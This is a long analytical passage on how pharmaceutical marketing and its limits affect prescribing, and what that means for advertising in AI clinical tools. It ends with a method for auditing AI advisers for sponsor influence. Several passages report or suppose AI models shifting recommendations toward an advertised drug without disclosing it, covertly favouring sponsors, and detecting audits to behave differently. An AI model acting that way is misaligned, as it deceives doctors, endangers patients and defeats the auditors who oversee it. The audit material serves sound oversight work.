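A hospital's rules on drug reps also affect doctors who don't work there. Drug companies plan their sales teams by region, so if a large hospital turns reps away, a company has less reason to keep many of them nearby. Independent cardiologists in the area then get fewer lunches, although no rule stops them from accepting. In *No Free Lunch* (2024), Grennan, Myers and colleagues used this side effect to study about 12,250 cardiologists and two branded statins, Pfizer's Lipitor and AstraZeneca's Crestor, in 2011 and 2012.

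The calculation works roughly like this:

*effect of meals = difference in prescribing ÷ difference in the share of doctors who get meals*

Suppose cardiologists near strict hospitals are 10 percentage points less likely to get meals from Crestor's maker and prescribe 3% less Crestor than similar cardiologists elsewhere. If the missing meals are the only reason, the whole 3% difference comes from 10 doctors in every 100, so meals must raise a doctor's prescribing by about 30%.

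As in Marquardt and Ryan's study, the estimate is wrong if strict and lenient regions differ in other ways. Grennan and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which of 129 characteristics of doctors, hospitals and markets to adjust for, and found that the result held only if they included characteristics of the region.

The estimate for cardiologists by Grennan, Myers and colleagues has fallen with each version. *Physician-Industry Interactions*, the 2018 draft, put it at 73%, which is the source of the roughly 70% figure. *No Free Lunch*, the August 2020 draft, put it at 45%, and the final manuscript of September 2024 put it at 34%. The latest figure is the one to use. Only the 2018 estimate came close to explaining a halving of branded prescriptions in the Massachusetts border counties, since taking away a 34% increase would cut prescribing by only a quarter.

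Thirty-four percent is still a very large effect for lunches with a median value of $66 a year. But it measures the effect of a cardiologist's whole relationship with a company, not of one meal. Grennan and colleagues counted a doctor as having a relationship if their data showed that the company had ever provided the doctor a meal, and nearly three quarters of the doctors who received a meal in one year received another the next. They cite an estimate from the early 2000s that reps selling these two drugs saw each doctor they targeted seven to ten times a year.

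### How much doctors differ

The effect of meals varied widely around the average. Grennan and colleagues estimate that meals raised prescribing by 54% among the cardiologists whom companies chose to feed, but would have raised it by 8%, too little to distinguish from zero, among those whom companies avoided.

Statin makers tended to buy meals for cardiologists who had many patients, responded strongly to reps and would otherwise have prescribed less of the promoted drug than their colleagues. The meals raised their prescribing roughly to the level of everyone else's. Selection usually makes marketing look more effective than it is, but here it hid the effect. In 2011, a promoted statin had an average market share of 3.3% among cardiologists who received meals from its maker and 3.6% among the rest, so a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that meals reduced prescribing.

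The differences also explain why companies left some doctors alone. After paying for the reps and the food, a company gained $2,417 a year from the median cardiologist it fed. It would have lost $1,207 by feeding the median cardiologist it had ignored. Most of that loss would have been the cost of the rep, so a cheap AI seller could make it profitable to reach the ignored cardiologists. But if they don't respond to persuasion, reaching them for five cents each would still gain almost nothing.

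About two thirds of cardiologists accepted a meal from at least one of the two companies, and nearly all of those who did seem to have responded. So a limit on meals would have to cover most cardiologists to remove most of the effect.

### Patients who would go without

Grennan and colleagues then used their model to simulate a ban on meals, and branded statin prescriptions fell by 19%. The drop was less than 34% because some cardiologists were getting no meals and many of the others were getting them from both companies, whose efforts partly canceled out.

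Total statin prescriptions fell by 5%. For every 100 branded prescriptions lost, about 42 patients got a cheap generic instead, as supporters of a ban would hope, and the other 58 got no statin.

Whether the ban is good for patients depends mostly on those 58. Branded statins cost about seven times as much as generics, and high prices discourage patients from filling prescriptions that would help them. Meals lead to more people being treated, which offsets some of the harm from the companies' own prices. But this is an expensive way to get more people treated, because the meals promote the expensive drugs.

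Grennan and colleagues define a "decision error" as the amount by which doctors and patients undervalue a month of statins. If there is no error, and everyone who would benefit enough already takes a statin, the ban helps patients and saves insurers money. The ban does consumers more harm than good, counting what insurers pay, once the error exceeds $225 a month. Using a large trial of statins, they estimate that a month's treatment is worth $516 and that the error is $368. By that estimate, the ban would hurt patients, and the loss would be a little over half as large as the gain from the arrival of generic Lipitor.

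The $516 figure comes from a trial of British patients over 60 with heart disease, diabetes or similar conditions, who stood to gain more from statins than most people. Grennan and colleagues calculate that a ban would hurt consumers if more than 61% of the Medicare patients in their data benefited as much as the people in the trial. That seems possible for patients who see a cardiologist, though 61% is a large share. The researchers also warn against extending the result to other drugs, and cite OxyContin, whose marketing did terrible damage.

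Larkin and colleagues could not have detected this harm, because they measured each drug's share of the prescriptions that doctors wrote in its class, and a patient who leaves with no prescription doesn't count toward any share. A hospital where promoted drugs lost share to generics may have saved its patients money, left some of them untreated, or both. In an editorial published with the study and quoted in Psychiatric News, Colette DeJong and Adams Dudley argued that restricting reps "without replacing the education about novel drugs" carries its own risks.

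The same trade-off would arise with AI. An advertisement beside a doctor's question could remind the doctor to treat a condition that often goes untreated, and a ban would remove that reminder along with the bias. But an AI tool can give the same reminder without naming a brand, at almost no cost, so there is less reason to tolerate advertisements for the sake of the reminder.

### Doctors who trained under gift limits

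Some rules apply to medical students, who will prescribe for decades. Marissa King and colleagues (2013), in *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing of newly marketed psychotropic medications*, studied 14 American medical schools that had limited gifts by 2004. They examined whether graduates later prescribed three newly launched psychiatric drugs instead of older ones, comparing those who graduated before and after the limits with graduates of other schools from the same years.

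Doctors who had trained under the limits had 56% lower odds of choosing lisdexamfetamine, a new stimulant, and 75% lower odds of choosing paliperidone, a new antipsychotic. There was no clear difference for desvenlafaxine, a new antidepressant. The margins of error are wide, and the true reduction for paliperidone could be anywhere from 15% to 93%.

Andrew Epstein and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern among 1,652 psychiatrists from 162 residency programs, the hospital training that follows medical school. They compared the 2009 prescriptions of psychiatrists who finished training in 2001, before most policies limiting drug marketing took effect, with those of psychiatrists who finished in 2008. The drop in prescribing of heavily promoted antidepressants between the two groups was largest among graduates of the strictest programs.

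These effects appeared after the doctors had left the institutions that imposed the rules, so they are hard to explain by the loss of free lunches alone. Students who trained without reps around may have learned to look elsewhere for information about drugs, or never got used to welcoming reps. If so, it may matter which AI tools students learn with now. A student who uses an ad-supported tool for four years could come to see the ads as a normal part of medicine, though nobody has tested this.

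*Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a 2021 review, finds that organizations and areas with limits on drug marketing took up new medicines more slowly, especially in primary care. It counts this as a barrier, but whether slower uptake is bad depends on the drug. The delay saves money if a new drug does the same as a generic at ten times the price, but patients miss out on some benefit if the new drug works better.

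### A randomized trial of free samples

Only one of the limits on drug marketing has been tested in a randomized trial, and the trial was small. For *Do drug samples influence resident prescribing behavior?* (2005), Richard Adair and Leah Holmgren studied 29 trainee doctors at a clinic in a poor urban area. Half of them, chosen at random, agreed not to use free samples for six months. The researchers recorded 390 decisions to start a patient on a drug.

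| Choice of drug | With samples | Without samples |
|---|---|---|
| A drug that companies did not advertise | 65% | 73% |
| An over-the-counter drug | 25% | 39% |

Chance decided who could use samples, so selection can't explain the gap. But the trial's 390 decisions came from only 29 people, so one or two trainees with strong habits could move the averages. The doctors also worked in the same clinic, so those without samples may have heard about the promoted drugs from those with samples.

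The result fits Ahari's account of free samples. It is also encouraging for hospitals, because they can easily remove samples, whereas they can't stop their doctors from having friends in the drug industry.

### Industry codes

Drug companies also limit themselves. Their American trade association, PhRMA, adopted a voluntary code on dealings with doctors in 2002 and tightened it from January 2009. The revised code barred reps from giving doctors branded pens and mugs or taking them to restaurants. It still allows a modest meal in the doctor's office alongside a presentation.

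The PhRMA code banned the most conspicuous gifts but still allowed cheap meals, the gift companies use most. Cheap meals seem to influence doctors about as much as expensive ones, so companies lose little by giving up the expensive ones. PhRMA also can't fine a company that ignores the code, which makes the code resemble the policies at the eight weaker centers in Larkin and colleagues' study, which limited gifts but had no real penalty.

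The 2009 code also covered visits to the comparison doctors in that study, and their prescribing of promoted drugs declined only slightly over the whole period. Other things were changing at the same time, so this is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that the code had much effect.

Some European codes have more force, because an industry body hears complaints and collects charges from companies that break the rules. Anna Zetterqvist, Juan Merlo and Shai Mulinari (2015) counted the breaches in Britain and Sweden from 2004 to 2012 and found more than one a week in each country. This shows that the complaint systems catch violations, but that the charges were not high enough to stop them.

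Bhadraj and Mangalasserri describe drug marketing as moving towards a mixture of visits and digital contact, which codes and hospital rules about visits don't fully cover. A rule that keeps reps out of the wards, for example, doesn't apply to an email, a video call or an advertisement in the software doctors use there.

### Proposals for AI tools that carry advertising

In a June 2026 commentary in JAMA, the physician Nina Singh and the legal scholar Michelle Mello proposed limits on advertising in AI tools for doctors. A summary that Silva reposted in *AI-Powered CDS in Medicine* lists four proposals: clear separation of ads from clinical answers, transparent labels, strict limits on targeting ads by the doctor's question, and ongoing oversight by health systems and professional organizations.

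Singh and Mello do not call for a ban on advertising in AI tools. Subscription tools avoid some of the risk, but advertising funds access for doctors whose employers don't subscribe. A ban could leave a rural practice with a worse tool or none, much as a ban on drug company meals for doctors could leave some patients without a statin.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells journals not to sell ads meant to appear next to an article about the same product, as EBSCO notes in *Are physicians easy prey?* EBSCO adds that some AI tools now do what this rule forbids, and that a drug ad can appear while the doctor waits for an answer. EBSCO has an interest in the argument because it sells a competing tool without drug ads.

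The proposals differ a great deal in how much drug marketing can tell us about them:

| Limit on AI tools | Nearest rule in drug marketing | Evidence on that rule |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight by health systems | Hospital policies with penalties | Promoted drugs lost 8.7% of their share on average, mostly at strict centers |
| Labels | Disclosure of payments and of trial funding | Mixed |
| Separation of ads from answers | Keeping reps out of patient-care areas | Tested only together with other limits |
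| No matching of ads to questions | Limits on using prescribing records for sales | No separate test |
| The journals' rule on nearby ads | The same rule, in print | No known test of its effect on prescribing |
| The EU ban on manipulative AI | None that regulates the technique rather than the claim | None |

### Oversight by hospitals

Oversight by health systems is the proposal with the best evidence. Hospitals have changed what their doctors prescribe when they set several limits and enforced them. For AI, the equivalent would be a list of approved tools, a contract that forbids drug advertising in the version the hospital's doctors see, and a way to check that the supplier complies.

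A hospital has some power to insist on this, because a company needs the hospital's agreement to put its AI inside the hospital's records software. Drug reps never needed that agreement to meet a doctor at a restaurant. But if the approved tool is slower or worse than a free one, doctors will use the free one on their own phones, and the hospital may never know.

Hospitals could also get better evidence than Larkin and colleagues had. A hospital with 1,000 doctors could have its software supplier turn off the ads for a random 500 and compare what the two groups prescribe. This would only require changing a setting, whereas no one could have run such a trial with reps, because they meet doctors in corridors and canteens. Detecting an effect of a few percent would probably take several hospitals.

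### Labels or separation

Labeling an ad warns the doctor, but it doesn't protect the answer from the ad's influence if the ad is already in the model's input. Separation addresses this by keeping the ad away from the model that writes the answer.

In the drug-ad experiment, most of the models moved towards the advertised drug even though the ad was labelled. Doctors also couldn't count on the models to pass the warning on, since the share of answers that mentioned the ad ranged from 5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 56% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*. Separation would have prevented the whole effect, so it should come first, with labels for any ads that remain on the screen.

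Drug marketing offers only a loose parallel for separating selling from advice inside software. Many of the stricter hospitals barred reps from patient-care areas, which physically separated selling from treatment, but they also limited gifts and punished violations, so the effect of separation alone is unclear. Separation is also harder to see in software than in a hospital corridor. OpenEvidence, for example, promises it, but outsiders have no easy way to check.

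### Matching ads to questions

Ads vary in how much they rely on what the company knows about a doctor. An ad for a blood thinner might go to every cardiologist, or only to doctors who have read about atrial fibrillation in the past month, or it might appear only when someone asks which blood thinner suits a 78-year-old with weak kidneys. A strict limit would allow the ad that goes to every cardiologist but forbid the one that appears in response to the question.

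The last kind uses a doctor's typed question, which shows a seller that the doctor is still deciding, whereas prescribing records show only what the doctor chose last month. An ad is probably worth more while the doctor is deciding, and advertisers presumably pay for matching because they think so too. But no published study has measured how much matching adds to prescribing. The rules on prescribing records don't fill the gap, because the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law and Massachusetts introduced its opt-out together with gift limits and disclosure, so the opt-out's own effect is hard to isolate.

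An American law against matching could also fail for the same reason Vermont's did if it singled out marketing. A private hospital that writes the same limit into a contract avoids this problem, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private buyers. This is another reason to start with hospitals.

### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

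The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and if that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Someone else can suffer the harm, so the ban could cover an AI that deceives a doctor and injures a patient. An alert like Practice Fusion's, which concealed a sponsor and steered patients towards dangerous opioids, might well meet all the conditions if an AI system produced it.

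Most paid influence on doctors would not count as harmful manipulation under the Act. Suppose a company pays an AI tool to describe its blood thinner slightly more favorably than an equally good rival. The doctor prescribes it, the patient does just as well, and the insurer pays more. A regulator would struggle to show significant harm to anyone, even if this happened a million times. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising that complies with the law, are also not harmful manipulation in themselves.

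## What audits, prosecutions and independent advice changed

Drug companies can legally keep visiting most doctors, so some safeguards have to work while the selling continues. Prosecutors and outside monitors can check whether a company is paying for recommendations. Medicare and private insurers can check what doctors prescribe. Independent advisers can visit doctors as reps do, but without selling anything. Researchers have tested independent visits and checks on doctors in hundreds of randomized trials, but hardly anyone has measured whether prosecuting companies changes prescribing.

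### Prosecuting companies that pay for recommendations

Practice Fusion violated the Anti-Kickback Statute by taking money for a recommendation. The statute also covers payments meant to induce or reward orders and referrals, as Faegre Drinker's *OIG Urges Caution on Speaker Programs* (2020) explains. It applies to both the payer and the recipient. A payment with a legitimate purpose can still be illegal if another of its purposes is to induce or reward business from federal programs, according to an article on JD Supra, a website for law firms' publications.

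Suppose a company pays a cardiologist $2,000 for a lecture as a thank-you for prescribing its drug. The payment would be illegal even if the lecture was useful. But prosecutors have to prove what the company intended, so they depend on internal messages, such as those in which Practice Fusion's staff discussed Purdue's return on investment.

Most companies settle, because a conviction can shut them out of Medicare and Medicaid, which few drug companies could survive. The settlement often comes with a corporate integrity agreement, typically for five years. Under the agreement, the company hires an outside organization to check samples of its payments and report to the government. Some companies also have to send compliance staff on sales visits.

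Many of these cases concern speaker programs, in which a company pays one doctor to talk to others about its drug. *OIG Releases Alert Surrounding Sponsored Speaker Programs* (Luke, 2020) describes civil and criminal cases against companies and individual professionals. Novartis, for example, agreed in 2020 to pay $678 million and sharply cut back its speaker programs after prosecutors accused it of using sham events to reward doctors for prescribing its drugs.

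That November, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), which investigates fraud in federal health programs, issued a Special Fraud Alert about paid talks. Companies had reported paying health professionals nearly $2 billion over three years to give them (Siddiqui and Wasserstein, 2020, *OIG Fires Another Warning Shot at Drug and Device Companies' In-Person Speaker Programs*). According to another JD Supra article, OIG wrote that it was "skeptical about the educational value of such programs" and advised companies to find less risky ways to inform doctors. Its warning signs included free alcohol, repeated talks with no new information, and sales staff choosing the speakers.

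No published study appears to show that the alert changed prescribing, and any effect would be hard to measure. The alert created no new law, and the pandemic had already moved most speaker programs online. General payments to doctors fell by about two fifths in 2020, so any change in prescribing around that time could have several causes.

The closest evidence on prosecutions is discouraging. Doctors prescribed the epilepsy drug Neurontin mostly for unapproved ("off-label") uses, and in 2004 its maker agreed to pay $430 million over how it had promoted them. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues found that the prosecution did not deter off-label prescribing of the drug (*False Claims Act Prosecution Did Not Deter Off-Label Drug Use in the Case of Neurontin*, 2011). Similarly, prosecutors got Practice Fusion's opioid alerts switched off, but the extra prescribing continued.

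Penalties may still deter other companies from starting such schemes. Nobody can count the schemes that companies decided against, so a study of prescribing after one settlement could miss most of the law's effect.

The Anti-Kickback Statute is useful against biased AI because it covers payments to software companies, which Open Payments leaves out. An AI company that took money from a drug maker to recommend its drug could face the same charge as Practice Fusion. But the evidence could be harder to find. Purdue's marketing director asked for changes to the wording of a menu that anyone could later read, whereas an AI company could favor a sponsor by slightly adjusting how its tool ranks medical studies.

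### Letters to doctors who prescribe the most

Adam Sacarny and colleagues (2018) tested whether Medicare could change prescribing by writing to doctors. They chose quetiapine, the antipsychotic first sold as Seroquel, which doctors often prescribe for problems it has not been shown to help. The trial included the 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed the most quetiapine under Medicare, about 5% of those who prescribed it. Medicare sent three letters to half of them, chosen at random, telling them that they prescribed far more quetiapine than their peers and that their prescribing was under review. It sent the other half a letter about an unrelated rule.

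The doctors who got the warnings prescribed 11.1% less quetiapine than the others over nine months and 15.7% less over two years, measured in days of treatment. For comparison, Shapiro's estimates imply that a sales visit raised Seroquel prescriptions by 6% over a year, with most of the effect in the first three months.

The doctors' patients received only 3.9% less quetiapine over the nine months, which suggests that some of them got it from another doctor. The fall was larger for patients with little medical reason to take the drug (5.9%) than for those whose treatment followed the guidelines (2.4%). Hospital visits and deaths did not clearly differ between the two groups. *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes*, a 2024 follow-up, covers 92,874 patients with dementia and also reports a fall in quetiapine use without clear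 harm.

It is unclear how much of the quetiapine letters' effect came from the comparison with peers and how much from fear of an investigation. In an earlier trial by Sacarny and colleagues, Medicare sent a letter to doctors who prescribed unusually large amounts of tightly controlled drugs, such as strong opioids, with no detectable effect. The quetiapine letters also faced little competition from marketing, because cheap generic versions had been on sale since 2012 and companies had little reason to send reps to promote the drug.

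Letters like these are a form of audit and feedback, which means measuring professionals' work against a standard and showing them the result. *Audit and feedback* (2026), a review by the medical evidence organization Cochrane, covers 292 randomized trials. The median result was a rise of 2.7 percentage points in how often professionals did what the feedback recommended. About a quarter of the results showed no improvement, and another quarter showed gains of 8.6 points or more. The weighted average was 6.2 points, but because the median was much lower, a typical program will probably produce a smaller gain than the average.

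In the Cochrane review, feedback worked better when it covered a doctor's own decisions instead of a team's, compared them with those of top performers, and came with a plan for improvement. It also worked better when it involved a respected colleague the doctor already knew. Comparing doctors with the average of all their peers made no clear difference, and repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers. These patterns come mostly from comparing different trials, so they are less certain than the overall effect.

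Comparing doctors with their peers would not reveal an AI tool that biased all of them equally. Suppose every cardiologist in a region uses the same tool, and it raises the share of patients who get a certain blood thinner from 50% to 52%. No cardiologist would stand out, because the average would rise too. To notice the change, Medicare would need a standard fixed in advance or a comparison with doctors who do not use the tool, such as the one Li and Zhou made for the opioid alerts.

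### Insurers' rules on the screen

Insurers influence many prescriptions before the doctor writes them. Each insurer has a formulary, a list of the drugs it covers, which also determines what the patient pays and whether the doctor must ask for approval first. *Information technology and agency in physicians' prescribing decisions* (Epstein and Ketcham, 2014) combined a randomized experiment on doctors with data on sales visits and free samples. When doctors had software that showed them the formularies, the formularies influenced their prescribing far more than visits and samples did. Without the software, formularies had a much smaller effect.

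Carey and colleagues say this result shows the power of paperwork, but formularies also affect what patients pay, and doctors may not want them to pay more. Either way, it matters a great deal that the software showed the rules while doctors were choosing a drug, because insurers already had these rules and many doctors evidently did not know or remember them.

This is good evidence that software can influence doctors more than a sales rep can. But the insurer is not a neutral adviser, because it saves money when doctors prescribe cheaper drugs. A hospital that replaced drug ads with formulary messages would probably lower its patients' bills, but it would still need to check that the cheaper drug suited each patient.

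### Independent visits

In academic detailing, trained staff with nothing to sell visit doctors and present the independent evidence on treatments. *Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach* (Avorn and Soumerai, 1983) tested the idea on 435 doctors in four states. The goal was to reduce prescriptions of three kinds of overused drug: a painkiller, an antibiotic, and drugs meant to improve blood flow. Pharmacists offered to visit one group of doctors, who were also mailed "unadvertisements" for these drugs. A second group got only printed material, and a third got nothing.

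In the trial, doctors who received a visit as well as printed material prescribed 14% less of the targeted drugs than those who received nothing, and the effect lasted at least nine months. The printed material alone made no clear difference. An AI conversation falls between a leaflet and a visit, because the doctor can ask questions but does not meet anyone. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with AI conversations as a fourth group, which would show whether their effect is closer to that of a leaflet or a visit.

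Two later reviews also found that such visits improve prescribing. Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* (2007) covers 69 randomized trials with more than 15,000 professionals. For prescribing, the median improvement was 4.8 percentage points, and the middle half of the results fell between 3.0 and 6.5. Visits did slightly better than audit and feedback in the few trials that compared them directly.

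Rome, Dancel and colleagues (2025), in *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, reviewed 118 newer studies and rated 36 of them least likely to be biased. In 25 of the 36, at least one kind of prescribing clearly improved. The share of patients who received the targeted drugs changed by a median of 4.0 percentage points in the intended direction. They compare this with 5.6 points in the earlier Cochrane review, but that figure covers all kinds of professional practice. The Cochrane figure for prescribing is 4.8, so the effect may have shrunk less than their comparison suggests. Avorn is one of the reviewers, and some of the others work for Alosa Health, a nonprofit that runs academic detailing programs, so they have an interest in the result.

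These figures look much larger than the effect of drug companies' visits, partly because they are in percentage points. To put both on the same scale, the table uses a drug with a 19.3% share of its class, the average for promoted drugs in Larkin and colleagues' study of teaching hospitals.

| What doctors experienced | Change in percentage points | Change in percent, from a share of 19.3% |
|---|---|---|
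| A year of drug company payments (middle value) | 0.8 | 4% |
| Hospital limits on reps and gifts | 1.7 | 8.7% |
| Audit and feedback (median) | 2.7 | 14% |
| Academic detailing, 2025 review (median) | 4.0 | 21% |
| Academic detailing, 2007 review (median, prescribing) | 4.8 | 25% |

Academic detailing programs choose habits that clearly need to change, while a rep often has to persuade doctors to switch from one acceptable drug to another. Of the 36 stronger studies in Rome and colleagues' review, 26 also used other methods, such as feedback or reminders, which may account for part of the effect. The evidence therefore doesn't show that an independent visitor is five times as persuasive as a rep.

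Results in the individual trials depended heavily on the starting point. In Nepal, health workers who had four short visits about treating children's diarrhea followed the guidelines 48.5 percentage points more often than others. In Britain, a seminar at each practice and online lessons reduced antibiotic prescriptions by 4.2%. In Boston, doctors who had a visit about opioids and a nurse to help monitor patients followed the guidelines 29.1 percentage points more often, but the trial found no change in early refills, which the visit and nurse were also meant to reduce.

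Drug companies have a big advantage in scale over academic detailing programs. A rep's visit pays for itself through extra sales, so a company can send reps back every month in every state. Academic detailing saves money for insurers and patients, but the programs earn nothing from the prescriptions they change, so they need other funding for each visit. The U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs runs a large national program and keeps some of the savings because it also pays for its patients' drugs.

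Software can give independent advice to more doctors. *The Impact of Information Technology on the Diffusion of New Pharmaceuticals* (Arrow, Bilir and Sorensen, 2018) found that doctors who used an electronic drug reference were more likely to prescribe generics and quicker to start using new ones, but no quicker to adopt new branded drugs. A new generic is medically much the same as the brand it copies, so the reference probably helped more by showing prices or insurance coverage than by teaching doctors about the drugs. An AI adviser with no sponsor could do the same and also answer questions as a visiting pharmacist does.

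### How to audit an AI adviser

An auditor can test whether a sponsor influences an AI adviser by experimenting on the AI itself, which was never possible with a drug rep. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested what 41 LLMs from eight developers recommend for mental health problems. The study did not cover sponsorship, but its method needs only a few changes to do so.

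The auditor begins by choosing a fixed set of cases. Flathers and colleagues wrote 19, including depression, insomnia and binge eating, and a psychiatrist approved the wording. Two were controls in which little or no treatment was necessary, such as grief three weeks after a spouse's death. An audit for sponsorship should mostly use cases where two or more drugs are about equally good, because a sponsor can influence those recommendations most. It should also include such controls to test whether a sponsor can get the AI to recommend a drug to someone who doesn't need one.

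Next, the auditor has the AI answer every case with no sponsor, then with drug A's maker as the sponsor, and then with a rival drug's maker, keeping everything else the same. Suppose the AI recommends drug A in 50% of answers without a sponsor, 56% when A's maker pays and 45% when the rival pays. The AI's general tendency to recommend drug A is the same throughout, so the 11-point gap between the last two figures comes from the sponsorship.

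Flathers and colleagues show how easily versions of a question can differ in more than who is asking. They wrote each case in three versions, as if a doctor, a relative or the patient were asking. When they simply asked what the model would recommend for binge eating, it named the drug lisdexamfetamine in 92% of answers to the doctor's version but only 18% of answers to the patient's. But in the 17 cases that had a diagnosis, the doctor's version always named it, while the patient's version named it in only seven. The gap therefore reflects what the person told the model as well as who was asking.

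Auditors also need to keep the question the same across tests. When Flathers and colleagues asked whether the model would recommend any procedures for obsessive-compulsive disorder, 95% of answers recommended deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. Most of those answers reserved it for patients whom other treatments had failed. When they asked an open question about the same patient, only 13% of answers recommended it. A sponsor might therefore gain a lot by having a tool suggest a follow-up question that leads to its product, so auditors should test suggested questions as well as answers.

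The auditor then repeats each run, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. Flathers and colleagues asked every question three times and collected 35,055 answers. That is plenty for describing 41 models together, but for one model, one type of asker and one question, it leaves 57 answers (19 cases × 3). By the rule of thumb for the size of a reliable test, 57 answers with a sponsor and 57 without would reveal only a gap of about 26 percentage points:

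*answers needed in each group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²*

If the AI recommends the drug half the time, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes 1,600 answers in each group, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes 10,000. A 2-point rise would be a 4 percent increase, similar to the effect of a year of drug company payments to doctors. At about five cents a conversation, the 20,000 answers for both groups would cost $1,000, so an audit can afford to look for effects this small.

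If the auditor does the sponsored runs in May and the unsponsored runs in June, a model update in between could look like the effect of the sponsor. Flathers and colleagues could fix the exact version of only five of their 41 models, and developers can update some of the others without notice. Alternating between sponsored and unsponsored runs on the same day avoids this problem.

Comparing recommendation rates requires reading all the answers. Flathers and colleagues used another LLM to do this and checked a sample of its work against human readers. The LLM agreed with the humans on whether an answer advised against a treatment about as well as the humans agreed with each other. This check is essential, because Maier and colleagues got quite different rates from different LLM judges. The auditor should also count warnings and words for each drug, since the chatbot that promoted certain books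 did so mainly by describing the others less favorably.

Flathers and colleagues found that AI models' answers sometimes favored branded products. When models mentioned lisdexamfetamine to doctors, they used its brand name, Vyvanse, 67% of the time, but they called the antidepressant sertraline by its brand name, Zoloft, only 17% of the time. They recommended the apps Headspace and Calm for all 19 cases. Flathers and colleagues can't tell whether marketing caused this or whether these names were just common in the training data. Comparing answers with and without a sponsor would show only the effect of sponsorship inside the tool. It would miss the effect of companies filling the web with pages designed to make AI models recommend their products. To detect that, auditors have to repeat the same cases over the years.

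The last step is to match the tool's logs with what doctors prescribed. A change in the AI's answers matters only if doctors act on it:

*change in prescribing = change in recommendation rate × share of doctors who switch because of the recommendation*

If a sponsor raises the rate at which an AI tool recommends its drug by 10 percentage points, and a fifth of the doctors who see a changed recommendation switch, prescribing rises by 2 points. Turning off the sponsor's material for a random half of users would measure this effect, and a hospital could do that with ads. Researchers would need logs of the date, the answer, the sponsor and the version of the tool the doctor used, but not patients' names.

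### What outsiders cannot check

Flathers and colleagues sent their questions to the models without a system prompt. The products people use add instructions, memory and often web search, so a model that gives balanced answers in such a test can still be biased in the product. Someone who tests the product sees its answers but not the instructions behind them, so they can't test the same tool without the sponsor. They can compare answers before and after an advertising campaign begins, but new evidence or a model update at the same time could also change the answers.

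Outsiders also can't be sure that they are seeing what doctors see. A tool could show sponsored material only to cardiologists who prescribe a rival's drug, and an auditor with a new account would never receive it. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Software could detect an audit that uses a long series of standard medical cases more easily than a car can detect an emissions test.

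A doctor can ask the AI to disregard any sponsor, and a request like this nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations in the flight-booking tests. But the doctor can't see whether the request worked for a particular answer, or whether there was a sponsor at all. The instruction to favor a product might also apply to the search system that picks the studies, and that system may never receive the doctor's request.

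An outsider who finds that an AI tool clearly favors one drug can't show that anyone paid for it. Proving payment requires contracts and internal messages, which prosecutors can demand but researchers can't. Monitors depend on the company's cooperation, and prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had withheld information from its own overseer. Hospitals may be able to get access sooner by refusing to install an AI tool unless the company hands over the tool's instructions and logs and lets an auditor turn off sponsorship.
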